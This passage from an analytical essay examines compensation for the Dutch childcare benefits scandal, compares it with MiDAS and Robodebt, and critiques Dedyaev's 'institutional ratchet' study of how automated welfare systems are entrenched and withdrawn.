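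Parents could apply for compensation until the end of 2023. According to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), the ministry had recognised 43,753 of 69,577 applicants as victims by the end of 2025 and paid at least €30,000 to 43,301 of them. The average award was about €40,400. Nearly all applicants had received a decision, but about 8,700 of 19,903 objections were still open.

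These awards add up to roughly €1.8 billion. The government has budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole operation, according to the ministry's answers published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The operation also includes paying parents' debts, support from municipalities, schemes for children and former partners, and compensation for damage beyond the standard award.

Handling claims for that additional damage is now the main task. In a July letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), the responsible state secretary, Sandra Palmen, reported more than 20,000 claims and expected about 26,000. Under the original procedure, clearing the queue would have taken another ten to twenty years. The government replaced that procedure with two faster routes. One is the ministry's online service, which had dealt with just over 500 parents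 and signed about 75 agreements. The other is SGH, a foundation that works out the damage from each parent's own account and had about 7,250 claims waiting.

Four out of five parents choose the foundation, although it takes about three times as long to make an offer. It completes about 300 claims a month and would need to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). At 300 a month, it would complete 4,500 claims in the fifteen months that remained when the article appeared in September, well short of the number already waiting in July. The obstacle is recruitment rather than money. The foundation needs people who can listen to a parent and judge what the demands did to the family, and it can't recruit them as fast as parliament can approve a budget. The Dutch case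 therefore supports the lesson of the British probation service better than the Australian case does, since many Robodebt victims can take a fixed sum.

The standard award is also in dispute. In June the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims (Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the findings). If that is right, nearly half of the recognised victims should not have qualified, and the mistaken awards cost at least €600 million. Palmen calls the report incorrect and incomplete. The dispute is partly about whether the tax authority asked parents for documents before it stopped their benefit, which it often could not show. Palmen argues that the postal records show only that it sent a standard letter, not how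 a parent replied. Settling the matter would mean assessing every parent again, which she refuses to do. The state is therefore paying for its own poor records, as it should, but it may also be paying some people whom it treated correctly.

The number of people with a claim may still grow. *Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the state had acted unlawfully towards the children of one victim, because it could have foreseen that years of demands on their mother would harm them. The judgment is interim and concerns one family, but members of parliament, including van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, have already asked the government about it.

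| Case | Practice ended | Compensation | Years between | Cost beyond refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | 2015 | Final court approval in 2024 | 9 | US$20 million |
| Robodebt | 2019 | Last payments expected by July 2028 | About 9 | A$660.5 million |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2019 | Target of end 2027, at risk | At least 8 | €11.3 billion budgeted for the whole operation |

The three intervals are similar, but three of the best-known scandals in the field are a poor basis for a general rule.

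### The institutional ratchet

Dedyaev studied six American welfare systems and offers a general explanation of why such systems are hard to undo. The six are MiDAS, New York's fraud detection, the Allegheny child welfare score, the Illinois system that assigns Medicaid patients to private health plans, a homelessness prevention programme in Los Angeles County, and support for young people leaving foster care in Washington State.

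Dedyaev codes every system on six features, at two or more moments in its history.

| Feature | What Dedyaev looked for |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the system does what its official justification promises |
| Appeals | From none to an effective appeal with the state bearing the cost of error |
| Legal status | From internal practice to a statute that makes entitlement depend on the system |
| Human oversight | Nominal, after the system's output, or before it |
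| Main measure of success | Money saved and violations found, or people reached and harm prevented |
| Cost of error | Whether the state or the recipient pays |

The study draws on 52 documents and covers 14 time points, which gives 84 codings. Dedyaev concludes that welfare systems move easily from supporting people to controlling them but move back only under outside pressure, a pattern he calls the "institutional ratchet".

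An agency can report money recovered or fraud found within a single budget year, but it has no figure for families that did not become homeless. Managers who need to defend a budget therefore favour the functions that produce numbers. Software then entrenches the new practice, and a statute may entrench it further. Reversing it takes courts, legislation or scandal, and even these don't restore the original arrangement. After its settlements, Michigan still had a system for detecting fraud, now under tighter legal limits, and Dedyaev codes the cost of its errors as shared between the state and the claimant.

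Los Angeles County is the important exception. Its programme uses data from several agencies to predict who is likely to become homeless, so that staff can offer help. The conditions for a slide towards control were present, since California spent $24 billion on homelessness between 2018 and 2023 while the number of homeless people rose. Yet none of the six features moved towards control in four years. Dedyaev gives four reasons. The programme can't penalise anyone, so when it makes a mistake, the state helps someone who did not need it. People make the decisions, using the model's output as an aid. No law ties anyone's entitlements to the model, and outside researchers evaluate the programme continuously.

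The Washington State case adds a fifth condition, because the legislature wrote the aim of supporting young people into law in 2018 and again in 2022, when it also provided money. The designers had recorded at the start which kind of error they preferred.

### How far the ratchet can be trusted

Dedyaev did all the coding alone. He published the codebook, so other researchers could repeat the work, but nobody has yet shown that a second coder would reach the same results. That matters for judgements such as whether an appeal is "effective" or only formally available. The study's list of cases also has thirteen time points, one fewer than the total it gives, which suggests haste.

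He also chose each case for its role in the argument, such as MiDAS for forced reversal and Los Angeles for the absence of a slide. This is a reasonable way to study a mechanism, but it can't show how common the mechanism is. If one case in six resisted the slide in this sample, that doesn't indicate the share that did so in American welfare as a whole.

Dedyaev uses "drift" for any movement from support towards control, which is broader than its meaning in the theory of gradual change. In most of his examples somebody redirects a system, which is conversion. Illinois wrote automatic assignment to health plans into its law, which is layering or displacement, depending on what the law replaced. New York is closest to drift in the theory's sense, because claimants kept their formal right of appeal while it became harder to reach a member of staff. The difference between drift and conversion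 affects the remedy, since an agency can fix a staff shortage by hiring, but someone who has redirected a system will usually defend its new purpose.

Dedyaev also mistakenly writes that the New York and Michigan systems both emerged from the pandemic, although his own chronology starts Michigan's MiDAS in 2013. His test of whether crises cause the slide therefore fails, because it relies on comparing two systems that came out of the same crisis. The correct date arguably helps his conclusion, however, because MiDAS became punitive without a pandemic.

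The most serious problem is how Dedyaev measures the difficulty of reversal. Dedyaev contrasts the one administrative decision that started the false accusations with the nine years and $20 million needed to end them, but the accusations ended after about two years. The rest of the time went on a dispute over compensation. Comparing the effort of starting a system with the effort of repairing its damage would make almost any harmful policy look like a ratchet. A fairer comparison would set the effort of switching a system on against the effort of switching it off, and would count the damage separately.

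### Systems that ended quietly

Two broader studies include withdrawals that cost much less. *Automating Public Services* (Redden et al., 2022) covers 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand paused or cancelled. Lawsuits, protests and press investigations contributed to many of the cancellations, but the most common factor was the agency's own doubt that the system worked. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson et al., 2024) examines 40 cases in which organisations gave up an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. It describes six phases, from the discovery of a problem to the end of the system, and finds that campaigns often repeat some of them.

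The Illinois child welfare department easily withdrew a model in 2017 that predicted which children would die or suffer serious injury. The Chicago Tribune reported that the model had rated more than 4,000 children as at least 90% likely to do so, but had given little warning of several deaths that did occur. The state had spent less than $400,000 on the model, and the department's director ended its use without a court order or the need for a legislative vote.

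Dedyaev wrote in advance that a reversal through ordinary management, at a cost similar to that of the original change, would count against the claim that reversal is costly. The Illinois case comes close. But the Illinois model advised staff who handled reports of abuse and did not punish anyone by itself, and Dedyaev limits the claim to systems that can impose sanctions, have little or no human oversight before the output, and become more deeply fixed in law. Illinois does not refute this narrower claim, but the claim no longer covers most of the AI that governments use.

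Costly reversals may also look more typical than they are, because quiet withdrawals are less likely to leave a record. Suppose that agencies withdraw 100 systems, 80 of them quietly and 20 after a costly public dispute. A researcher who works from court files, audits and newspapers might find 15 of the 20 disputes but only 4 of the 80 quiet withdrawals. In that sample 79% of reversals would be costly, although the true share is 20%. Dedyaev acknowledges this bias. The two larger collections share it to some extent, because Redden and colleagues could include only cancellations that left a trace, and Johnson and colleagues left out systems that were dropped merely because they were useless.

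The American government inventory lists 314 retired systems, far more than either collection, but a count of retirements doesn't explain why agencies stopped using them. If inventories also recorded the reason and whether staff took over the work, they would show within a few years how often agencies withdraw systems by ordinary management. For now, the better-supported view is that stopping a system is often cheap, but undoing its decisions is expensive when it has taken money from people.

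### What makes a system easier to withdraw

Los Angeles County and Washington State have not withdrawn their models, so the conditions found there are direct evidence about preventing harm but only indirect evidence about ending it. The withdrawn systems can be used to check whether those conditions also apply to ending harm.

How easily a state can withdraw a system depends most on who pays for its errors. Suppose a model wrongly selects 300 people. If the state offers each of them $2,000 worth of help, it loses $600,000 at once but can stop the next day without owing anything. If it bills each of them $2,000, it appears to gain $600,000, but to stop, it must find and repay all 300 people and perhaps compensate them for years of hardship. Help given to the wrong people isn't available to others, but its cost appears in the budget from the beginning, which gives managers a reason to correct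 or drop a poor model themselves.

When officials judge each case before a decision goes out, the agency keeps the ability to work without the automated system. In Allegheny, hotline workers still decide whether to investigate, so the county could switch off the score and carry on with the same staff. In Michigan and Australia, a missing reply was enough to produce a debt without any official assessing the case. When the accusations proved wrong, somebody had to do the checks that an official should have done before the bill went out. The Dutch experience is a warning that human involvement isn't enough if the officials follow an unreasonable rule.

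Automated systems are also easier to withdraw when no statute requires them. No law authorised Robodebt's income averaging, so the Australian government could abandon it without asking Parliament. If it had obtained the amendment its lawyers thought necessary, a later government would have needed another one, and the people affected would have had a much weaker case for refunds. Illinois, by contrast, would have to change its law to stop assigning Medicaid patients automatically. Washington's statutes fix the aim of the programme but leave officials free to replace the model.

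Outside evaluation has the weakest record of the four. Allegheny's tool went through two commissioned evaluations, an academic audit, a national press investigation and federal scrutiny over nine years, and none of Dedyaev's six features changed. New York's comptroller could criticise the fraud figures but could not compel the labour department to change anything. Australian tribunals rejected income averaging for years while the scheme continued. Evaluation probably makes withdrawal easier only if somebody who can stop the system has agreed beforehand what result would make them stop it. Los Angeles County may soon provide a test, as a key part of its experimental evaluation is still to appear. If the results show that its model doesn't prevent homelessness, the county will have to decide whether to give it up even though it punishes nobody.
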